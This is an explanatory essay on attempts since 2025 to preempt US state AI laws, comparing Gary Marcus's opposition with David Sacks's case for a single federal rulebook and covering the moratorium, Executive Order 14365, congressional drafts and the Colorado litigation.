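# Gary Marcus and David Sacks on federal preemption of state AI laws

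## What was proposed, and what became of it?

Since 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence, or at least to narrow what states may regulate. This is called preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most American rules written specifically for AI are state rules, and blocking them would, for now, leave almost none. Supporters of preemption object to a "patchwork" of differing AI laws in up to fifty states. Gary Marcus has been among the most persistent public opponents of these attempts, and David Sacks was their leading advocate inside the White House for more than a year.

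Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He is best known as a critic of the claims AI companies make about their systems. He has never held government office, but in May 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee in favor of regulation, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

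Sacks is a venture capitalist who was an early PayPal executive and later co-founded Craft Ventures. In December 2024, Donald Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar, formally Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He served as a special government employee, a temporary federal adviser who can work up to 130 days a year and may keep a private job. He left the post in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

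Preemption rests on the Constitution's supremacy clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can replace state rules with its own, as it did for medical devices, where states may not add requirements that differ from the federal ones. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, grants in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the second approach has a respectable precedent. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress cut back federal regulation of the same things. But the act left in place state law on pilot licensing, airport zoning, damaged luggage and much else.

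The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, uses the word preemption only for the first course. It calls a temporary ban a moratorium, because such a ban suspends state authority but leaves the statutes on the books. The difference matters little to a state that wants to enforce its law next year.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put their first attempt into the bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It made some exceptions, notably for generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, that aren't specific to AI. The ban came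 with no federal rules. Bullock could find no earlier case in which Congress had preempted state law this broadly without an extensive federal scheme to accompany the preemption.

The House passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The bill was a huge package of tax and spending measures, so the vote doesn't show how many members supported the AI moratorium. Objections to the moratorium came from both parties. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* describes a letter to Congress in which 40 attorneys general warned that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending state laws. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, promised to do everything he could to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected more narrowly. Her state had a law protecting recording artists from AI imitations, and she wanted Congress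 to pass a federal replacement before it restricted the states.

The ban also faced a procedural obstacle, the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike from a reconciliation bill any provision with no real effect on the budget. A ban on state laws is not obviously a budget matter. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made it a condition of new funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. States that took a share of the money would have to hold off enforcing their AI laws. A state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws.

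On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought this condition negated the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the provision from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote against.

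That number, which opponents of preemption like to cite, is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz himself voted to strip the provision he had written. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, so senators who favored it had little to gain by voting to keep it. The vote was also only on whether this text, with no federal rules attached, should stay in this bill, so a senator who wanted a national standard to replace state laws could consistently vote to strip it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) records that Blackburn later released a federal AI framework of her own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, states that by September 2026 Cruz was working with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat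 Amy Klobuchar on a bill to override state AI laws. All four senators had been among the 99 who voted to strip the moratorium. Nobody knows how many senators would have opposed the five-year version in a close vote.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Outside reconciliation, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which in late 2025 meant at least seven Democrats. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, because Congress could not easily reject it. *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led the drive with emerging rules in New York and California in mind. Trump publicly backed the idea on 18 November. This attempt also failed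 when the leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in early December.

A draft executive order leaked the day after Trump's appeal. By 26 November, House members had opposed both the draft and the defense bill provision in a letter from the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025). Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. It appeared in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

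Litigation is the order's most direct tool. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including those the task force might challenge.

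States on that list would also lose BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money not spent on building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state might have to refrain from passing an AI law that conflicts with the order, or sign a binding promise not to enforce one while the grant runs.

Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state standards. He told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when a state law that requires a model to alter its "truthful outputs" in effect compels deception, which federal consumer law forbids. Officials had to consult Sacks at almost every step, and Trump told Sacks and the White House science adviser to write a legislative proposal for Congress.

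None of this voids a state law, because an executive order is only an instruction to the executive branch. The supremacy clause gives precedence to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president can displace state law only where one of those gives him the power. No statute gives him general power over state AI laws. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge to block each law, and a state may keep enforcing its law until a court stops it. An agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that authority, but an FTC policy statement is only the agency's reading of a statute. The funding clause applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Within days of the signing, Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's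 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Trump's order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and the states' own purchase and use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal. Nothing in the text keeps the task force from suing over a child safety law.

An order that cannot override state law can still deter legislators, since a lawsuit or a lost grant is expensive whatever a court eventually decides. The evidence that this one did so is mixed. MultiState describes direct White House pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, but *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties were still passing or pursuing AI bills by June 2026. The FTC also missed its March 2026 deadline for a statement, and on 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft.

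### Congress tries again, with rules attached

The White House published its legislative framework, a set of recommendations with no legal force, on 20 March 2026. Under the plan, states could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the plan would not preempt all state laws affecting AI, because states would keep generally applicable child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The plan is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but EPIC still judged it "light on protection".

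On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would preempt state and local laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models", and the preemption would lapse after three years. It would not preempt laws on the use or deployment of AI, generally applicable laws, or common law remedies such as product liability claims.

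In return, the draft would create federal duties, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

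The draft act's effect on the strongest state laws is unclear. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), Trahan's office wrote that the act would "federalize" the laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in California, New York and Illinois. Their main requirements would become national, and state attorneys general could enforce them. The act would also override California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking. The Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws, which seems inconsistent with a clause that covers any state law aimed at model development. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the paper that the draft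 "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could not set stricter rules than the federal ones.

Obernolte and Trahan answered part of that complaint in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) that states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas where the bill itself sets rules, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This limit is close to Bullock's recommendation that preemption should match the scope of the federal rules that replace state law. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

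### Colorado in court

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", and Trump's order singled it out by name. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims (*xAI v. Weiser*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the state violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies guard against unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

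No judge has ruled on that argument. Three days later the court paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law centered on notices to consumers. The new law drops the discrimination duties at the core of the suit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review.

The Justice Department added pressure with the federal suit, and the timing of the rewrite fits, but Colorado's retreat had other causes too. The state had postponed the 2024 act before anyone sued, and Polis had his own doubts about state regulation. He had supported the ten-year moratorium, as EPIC recalls in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

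The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 but may not be enforced at first. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general's agreement not to enforce also covers any successor law until the court rules on a request from xAI for an injunction, which is due within 28 days of the attorney general's formal rulemaking.

### December 2026

After five attempts in Congress and the White House, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act never came to a vote in the full House, and it expires with the current Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the terms are becoming more favorable to the states. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which, Broadband Breakfast reports, more protective state laws would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. It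 is unclear who would decide which laws are "more protective". In the Senate, talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had produced no public text by mid-September. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a better chance of a federal standard.

The state laws still stand. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, has applied since January 2026. Legislators had weakened it under industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) recounts in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, days after Trump's order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Republican-controlled Texas has enforced its AI act since January 2026; the law mainly forbids building or using AI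 with the intent to cause listed harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a further package that would, among other things, temporarily halt self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

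## Why does Marcus oppose preemption, and what would he accept?

Marcus objects to removing state AI rules when Washington has nothing adequate to replace them, but he is not against federal AI law, even if it replaces state law. He has held that position since the first moratorium, though he has become much more critical of the state laws he is defending.

### The open letter of May 2025

He first made the case at length in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues), an open letter he wrote with eight Democratic state legislators while the moratorium was before the House. One of them, Robert Rodriguez, was a chief sponsor of Colorado's AI Act. They argued that Congress had done almost nothing about the risks of AI while the states had begun to act. By their count, 31 states enacted AI-related laws or resolutions in 2024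 alone. The moratorium would block such laws for ten years and offer nothing instead. The public would then depend on companies regulating themselves, which the co-authors thought had already failed, as it had with social media.

They gave several examples of what states would lose. Twenty states had laws on the use of deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of people, in election campaigns. Colorado had passed its law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. States would also be unable to hold AI companies liable for contributing to catastrophic damage, as California legislators had tried to do in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect, so of these three examples, only the deepfake laws were protections people already had.

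The co-authors also overstated the ban's reach. They wrote that it would stop states from regulating AI "in any way" and would undo every state privacy law, but it exempted generally applicable laws. A state could still have used an ordinary discrimination statute against a bank whose software turned away minority borrowers, but it would have lost rules written specifically for AI, such as a requirement to test that software beforehand.

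The letter's polling evidence is weaker. Marcus and the legislators claimed that 82% of voters want a federal agency to regulate AI, citing the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors a cautious approach to the technology. They seem to have mixed up two results. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which covers a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters, reports that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56% supported a federal agency and 14% opposed one.

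Their other two figures come from Pew surveys. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* supports the first, that 52% of Americans in 2023 were more concerned than excited about AI. The letter also states that 67% doubt government oversight will be sufficient or timely. According to TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, 67% was the share of people familiar with ChatGPT who worried that government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots.

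Newer surveys also show that the public wants more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But 52% in the same survey wanted the federal government to take the lead. Many of them may doubt that it can, since the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% have little or no confidence in Washington's ability to regulate AI. So the polls support Marcus's premise that people want rules, but they don't show that people want the states to write them.

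The letter also answered Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued in the online journal Lawfare that a growing patchwork of state rules could hold American companies back in a race with China. Marcus and his co-authors called this a "false choice" because Congress was offering almost no lasting federal law to replace the state ones, let alone a coherent one. If Washington wanted to pass a comprehensive law "with teeth, more power to them", they wrote, but they did not expect it to. Their criticism described the moratorium fairly, and Marcus has repeated it ever since, though it has less force against later bills that include federal rules. Oddly, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), a shorter version of the letter written for Lawfare, left out the reply to Frazier and Thierer.

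Their answer on China is weaker. They argued that the United States and China build similar models by similar methods, so neither will gain a lasting lead, and that the "relatively modest" costs of regulation won't change this. They complained that Frazier and Thierer had not estimated those costs, but gave no estimate of their own. And a cost that is trivial for a trillion-dollar company may be serious for a startup. They added that China regulates AI more than the United States does and has caught up anyway. But they meant national rules, so the comparison supports regulation more than it supports leaving regulation to the states.

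### "Zero regulation"

By November 2025, preemption was back, in the defense bill and in a leaked plan for an executive order. In *Mayday*, a post in his Substack newsletter, Marcus wrote that replacing state standards with federal ones makes sense only if sensible federal standards exist, and that Congress had put nothing serious to a vote. He pointed out that airlines, cars and bakeries are regulated, while chatbots that tell children to kill themselves are not.

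Trump signed the order in December. Marcus concluded in *A sad day for America* that "we now essentially have zero regulation". He asked for rules between that and overregulation that would encourage innovation and still protect people.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because state AI laws stayed in force. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) pointed out that week that the order could not void them. California alone had passed 42 in a decade, according to a Stanford count in KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that many more state rules would take effect the next month. Laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products also apply to AI, but they mostly work after somebody has been hurt and don't generally make a developer publish a safety plan.

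Marcus acknowledged in the same post that the order might fail, calling its survival in court "another story". His claim is easier to defend as a description of federal statutes and a forecast of what would happen if the order worked. So far the order hasn't worked that well. Fortune (2026) reported that the state bills of 2026 were narrower than earlier ones but still covered chatbots' behavior toward children, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risk.

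### A test for AI laws

In a May 2026 Fortune essay, *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) made a complaint that usually comes from supporters of preemption. They wrote that state legislatures had introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150, and argued that many repeat existing protections at substantial cost. They also granted that when fifty states each address the same harm, compliance costs multiply without a proportional gain in protection. They recommended a three-stage test for any proposed AI rule.

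For example, a state bill on automated hiring might forbid employers from using AI that discriminates, require them to tell applicants when software screens them, and require a yearly bias test of the software.

At the first stage, a legislator replaces "AI" with "software" or "technology" and asks whether existing law deals with the harm. If it does, the state should publish guidance instead of passing a law, as Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, did in February 2026. The ban on discrimination fails this test, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already forbid employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software.

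Notice and testing are harder to dismiss. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors think existing law already covers the "auditability" of automated decisions. But neither statute generally requires employers to tell applicants that software rejected them, and people who don't know that are unlikely to sue. Existing law also depends on enforcement, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Hiring software often discriminates in this way.

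The essay is inconsistent about hiring. Its first stage treats hiring bills as often duplicating federal law, but its second stage lists discriminatory hiring software among the harms that "pass cleanly", a category for harms that existing law does not address. One way to reconcile the two passages is to split the bill, dropping the ban and letting the other two duties go forward.

The second stage weighs benefits against drawbacks under four headings: harm reduction, national security, the environment for innovation, and whether the rule widens the lead of large firms. For the hiring bill, the harm is measurable because an inspector can compare how often the software selects people from different groups. The bill has little bearing on national security. Notice is cheap and may increase trust in the software, but yearly testing costs money and will burden a small vendor more than a large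 one. A shared testing standard would reduce that difference.

Some of the essay's evidence of harm to innovation is poor. Sonnenfeld and colleagues cite Elon Musk's decision to move SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but the law that Musk called the final straw concerned what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity.

The last stage has four design questions. Does the rule fall on whoever can prevent the harm? Would the harm happen anyway through an unregulated substitute? Can the rule adapt, for instance through an expiry date? Can the agency in charge enforce it? The hiring bill needs a change on the first question, because the vendor built the software and is usually better placed to test it, while the employer deals with the applicants. Substitution is a worry in one respect, since an employer who gives up the software may go back to biased human recruiters. An expiry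 date is easy to add. Enforcement depends on whether the state has people who can interpret a bias test.

The remaining law is short. It requires employers to give notice, vendors to test, and the legislature to review the law after a few years. The essay assigns discrimination in automated hiring to the states, so the law would also pass its test of jurisdiction. A legislator who cares more about compliance costs could still reject the bill at the second stage, because the essay has no weights for its four headings. Sonnenfeld and colleagues accept this. They don't claim to resolve the tradeoff, but want lawmakers to state it for each bill.

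### What the test does to state laws and to preemption

California's SB 53 gets a mixed verdict under this test. Its reporting on catastrophic risk fills a gap, but Sonnenfeld and colleagues think several other provisions duplicate existing powers. They also dislike its thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ computing operations, because a developer might plan its computing to stay below them. They most like CalCompute, a program of shared computing infrastructure that doesn't restrict anyone.

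New York's RAISE Act has a cleaner case at the first stage, in their view, because amendments narrowed it. It is stricter in other ways: developers must report incidents within 72 hours, against California's 15 days, and a new state office can write further rules. The cost depends mostly on what that office does. (They describe the New York law as already in force, but it takes effect in January 2027.)

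They object to both laws mainly because the duties fall on developers, while catastrophic harms arise mostly once a model is in use. This is not convincing, because their own test is who can prevent a harm, not when it happens. If a model can help someone build a weapon, its developer is often best placed to discover that before release and add safeguards. The federal testing they recommend for dangerous models also relies on developers.

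The essay argues against broad preemption because it would also remove state laws that fill real gaps, such as those on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Narrow preemption of "conflicting compliance regimes" might be acceptable, but only with national minimum rules (a federal floor) that serve the same purpose as the state laws they displace.

The essay would have Washington, or compacts among several states, oversee frontier models, cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure and much of workforce policy. States would have primary responsibility for deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, election fraud, automated hiring discrimination and transparency in government purchasing. On frontier models, this is close to the White House framework of March 2026, under which states could not regulate AI development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover frontier models, which Marcus and his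 co-authors would rather leave to Washington. He still differs from the White House on this subject, mostly over what federal law must contain before it preempts the state laws.

That condition can be tested against the draft Great American AI Act, which appeared three weeks after the essay. The draft would make the main duties of the frontier laws national, which looks like the kind of exchange Marcus could accept. But it would also override California's training-data law, and federal duties on catastrophic risk would not serve the same purpose. The later FRONTIER Act fits the condition better because its preemption is narrower.

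Many opponents want more than that. The advocacy group Check My Ads objected that a draft of this kind would not make any company keep a dangerous product off the market. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so a federal floor could do everything it does and still not meet that standard. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

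The essay also leaves unclear how this condition would apply in practice. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline could count either as a conflicting regime that should be removed or as a stronger protection that the federal floor fails to replace.

The essay refines the position Marcus already held on preemption, but he has changed his mind about state laws, or at least his emphasis. In 2025 he co-wrote that there was "no serious argument" that the costs of regulation would affect the race with China, and he cited Colorado's act as an example of what the country stood to lose. In 2026 he co-wrote that Colorado had rolled back "onerous audit mandates". Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, had also pointed to more than 1,000 pending bills as a sign that the danger of a patchwork was real.

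The essay has three authors, so it may not reflect Marcus's own views exactly. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, he introduced it to his readers as a framework, not as support for any particular bill. The concession also doesn't commit him to preemption. If many state laws duplicate existing ones, removing the duplicates would do the public little harm, but a broad ban would also remove the useful laws.

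### Review before release

Marcus's position on pre-release approval, which would require developers to get government permission before releasing a model, is harder to pin down. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, he asked for a safety review "like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment", as quoted in Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. He also wanted a federal agency that could monitor AI systems after release and recall faulty ones. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should oversee AI, Marcus answered "Absolutely", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

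Marcus (2023) gave the details a month later in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large-scale deployment would have to submit a safety case, meaning its argument and evidence that the system is safe. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. He also called for licensing, mainly so that people could trace who was liable for harm.

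In early May 2026 the White House took up a similar idea. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described an order under which companies would release risky models only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Nine days later, the Fortune essay opposed mandatory approval of frontier models "as currently floated", while acknowledging that Marcus had proposed FDA-like vetting in 2023. Besides the burden on smaller firms, Sonnenfeld and colleagues had three objections: most harms come from how people deploy a model, users can turn to open-source models outside the system, and no federal agency has the capacity to evaluate the models.

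The first objection applies only partly to Marcus's 2023 plan, because the plan would review large deployments and not every new model. He also proposed building an agency with the capacity to do these reviews, though that would take years. The plan handles open-source models poorly, because a regulator could demand a safety case from a company that offers such a model to millions of people, but not from everyone who downloads a copy.

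The essay describes a narrower policy as acceptable: evaluating whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These evaluations would build on the voluntary agreements under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release.

On 2 June Trump signed an order encouraging companies to test models before release. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, Marcus welcomed it as very similar to his first request to the Senate, though he doubted that the government was acting in the public interest. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The FDA's review is effective because its permission is compulsory. Sacks praised the order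 but denied that it created an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus called the testing provisions too weak, because companies could ignore them, and too narrow, because they dealt mainly with cybersecurity. Yet in an essay a month earlier, he and two co-authors had recommended narrow evaluations and written favorably of voluntary ones. Perhaps that essay was a compromise, and Marcus himself still wants compulsory review of widely used systems. He and his co-authors had also allowed for a different approach, writing that "perhaps a better version could be formulated".

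## What is Sacks's case for a single federal rulebook?

Like Marcus, Sacks wants the federal government to write the main rules for AI. But he would require much less of the companies, and he wants to restrict state regulation before the federal rules exist. He made his case most fully in "One Rulebook for AI", which he posted on X on 8 December 2025, three days before Trump signed the executive order. He repeated much of it on Hugh Hewitt's radio show on 16 December, and had made parts of it earlier on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts.

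Sacks argues, roughly, that regulating AI companies is a federal job because they do business across state lines. If every state regulates them anyway, they will face fifty sets of rules, which startups will find hardest to handle, and China will catch up in the meantime. He also argues that some of those rules will push politics into the models, and that California's legislators will end up making the rules for the whole country because most large AI companies are there.

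### What the Constitution allows

A company may write a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and serve users everywhere over national networks. That is "clearly interstate commerce", Sacks wrote, as quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group. He is right, and this gives Congress ample power to regulate AI. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and since the 1940s the Supreme Court has read it to cover even local activity that, added together, affects such trade. Under the Supremacy Clause, the resulting federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it.

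In his open letter of May 2025, Marcus cited the Tenth Amendment against the moratorium. The amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. But the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so the objection is weak in court. It works better as a political argument that Congress should leave AI regulation to the states.

The amendment's one real limit is that Congress can't order a state to pass a law, refrain from passing one, or run a federal program. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private parties. The Court distinguished the Airline Deregulation Act, which also tells states what they may not do, because that law in effect gives airlines a federal right to operate under federal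 constraints alone. Defenders of the 2025 moratorium could have claimed a similar right for AI companies. A challenger would have answered that there were no federal AI constraints for the companies to operate under. The defenders would probably have won, but a bill that imposes federal duties, like the FRONTIER Act, is safer from this challenge.

Congress can also attach conditions to federal funding, but the conditions must be clear, related to the program's purpose, and not coercive. It is hard to show that a state's AI laws are related to the purpose of a broadband grant. Trump tries to establish that connection in his order, published in the Federal Register, by having the Commerce Department explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects.

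Sacks is wrong to add that the Framers meant to "reserve" this kind of activity for federal regulation. States regulate interstate businesses all the time, and they lose that power mainly when Congress takes it away. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* rightly argues that AI's interstate reach allows Congress to act but doesn't prevent states from acting.

Courts strike down some state laws even when Congress has not legislated on the subject, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. States may not discriminate against out-of-state business or, under the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), burden interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive for the local benefit. Arizona lost that case because it had required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state merely to promote its growers. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, finds it hard to construct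 a plausible *Pike* case against the state AI laws that preemption advocates dislike, partly because the Court treated safety laws differently.

A later case, *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), is worse for Sacks. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. An industry memo, the American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), stresses that the ruling left open whether a state can regulate conduct that is wholly outside its borders and does no harm inside them. A model trained in Texas and used by millions of Californians doesn't fit that description very well.

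Sacks told Hewitt that the First Amendment would provide some of the best arguments against state laws. A court might decide that mandatory safety reports are compelled speech. But the First Amendment binds Congress too, so a broad ruling on that ground could also invalidate the national disclosure standard that Trump's order asked regulators to consider.

Sacks said in Hewitt (2025), *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*, that the order was "not the preemption itself" and that Congress would have to pass a law.

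### Fifty sets of rules

Sacks's main example of the patchwork of state laws is SB 53, California's reporting law for frontier developers. He told Hewitt that if every state passed a similar law, companies would be filing with "50 different state regulators with 50 different deadlines". He said big companies "can always afford to comply", but startups would struggle to.

But SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* points out that HB 286, the Utah bill modeled on it, did the same. By Sacks's own account, the companies that have to file these reports can afford to. He gave Hewitt no estimate of the cost, and Marcus gave none in his 2025 letter. If each state's filing cost $100,000 a year, filing in all fifty would cost $5 million, or 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered.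 Even if the true cost were several times higher, it wouldn't threaten startups of ordinary size, because they wouldn't have to file.

The reports would also overlap. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and Sacks praised her for it, according to Model Republic. California allowed for a federal law to replace its own incident-reporting rules. Sacks said on *All-In* that SB 53 wasn't bad by itself, MeriTalk reports, but by December he was calling it "burdensome in and of itself".

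His argument is much stronger for laws on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 act had no revenue threshold. If twenty states passed their own versions, a ten-person company selling hiring software would have to track twenty definitions of a high-risk system, along with different requirements for notices and tests. A large competitor could spread the legal costs over far more customers. Marcus and his co-authors conceded something like this in their Fortune essay.

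But the bills in Congress don't address it. Even the draft Great American AI Act would leave state laws on using AI in place, and those are the laws a small software company is likely to face. The White House framework does better because it also covers lawful uses.

Sacks likes to compare the United States with the European Union, which at least tried to harmonize its rules. "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one", he said on *All-In*. His complaint about the number of rulebooks is fair, but the EU got its one rulebook by passing a comprehensive law, and Sacks objects to European-style regulation too. His own version would not really be one rulebook. He told Hewitt he leaned toward a "sectoral approach", in which existing agencies each regulate the AI in their field, with the Food and Drug Administration handling AI in drug development.

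### Ideology and California

Sacks objected that developers could comply with Colorado's law only by building "a new DEI layer" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models to keep outputs from having a disparate impact on protected groups. In the "One Rulebook" post, he wrote that this kind of meddling "is how we ended up with 'black George Washington'", a reference to the historically false pictures that Google's Gemini produced.

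The example doesn't support him. Google's system produced those pictures in February 2024, before Colorado passed its act, and no state had told Google to make them. The act also covered important decisions such as hiring and lending, not pictures of presidents. A developer could have met some of the act's duties by testing a system and warning customers about its limits.

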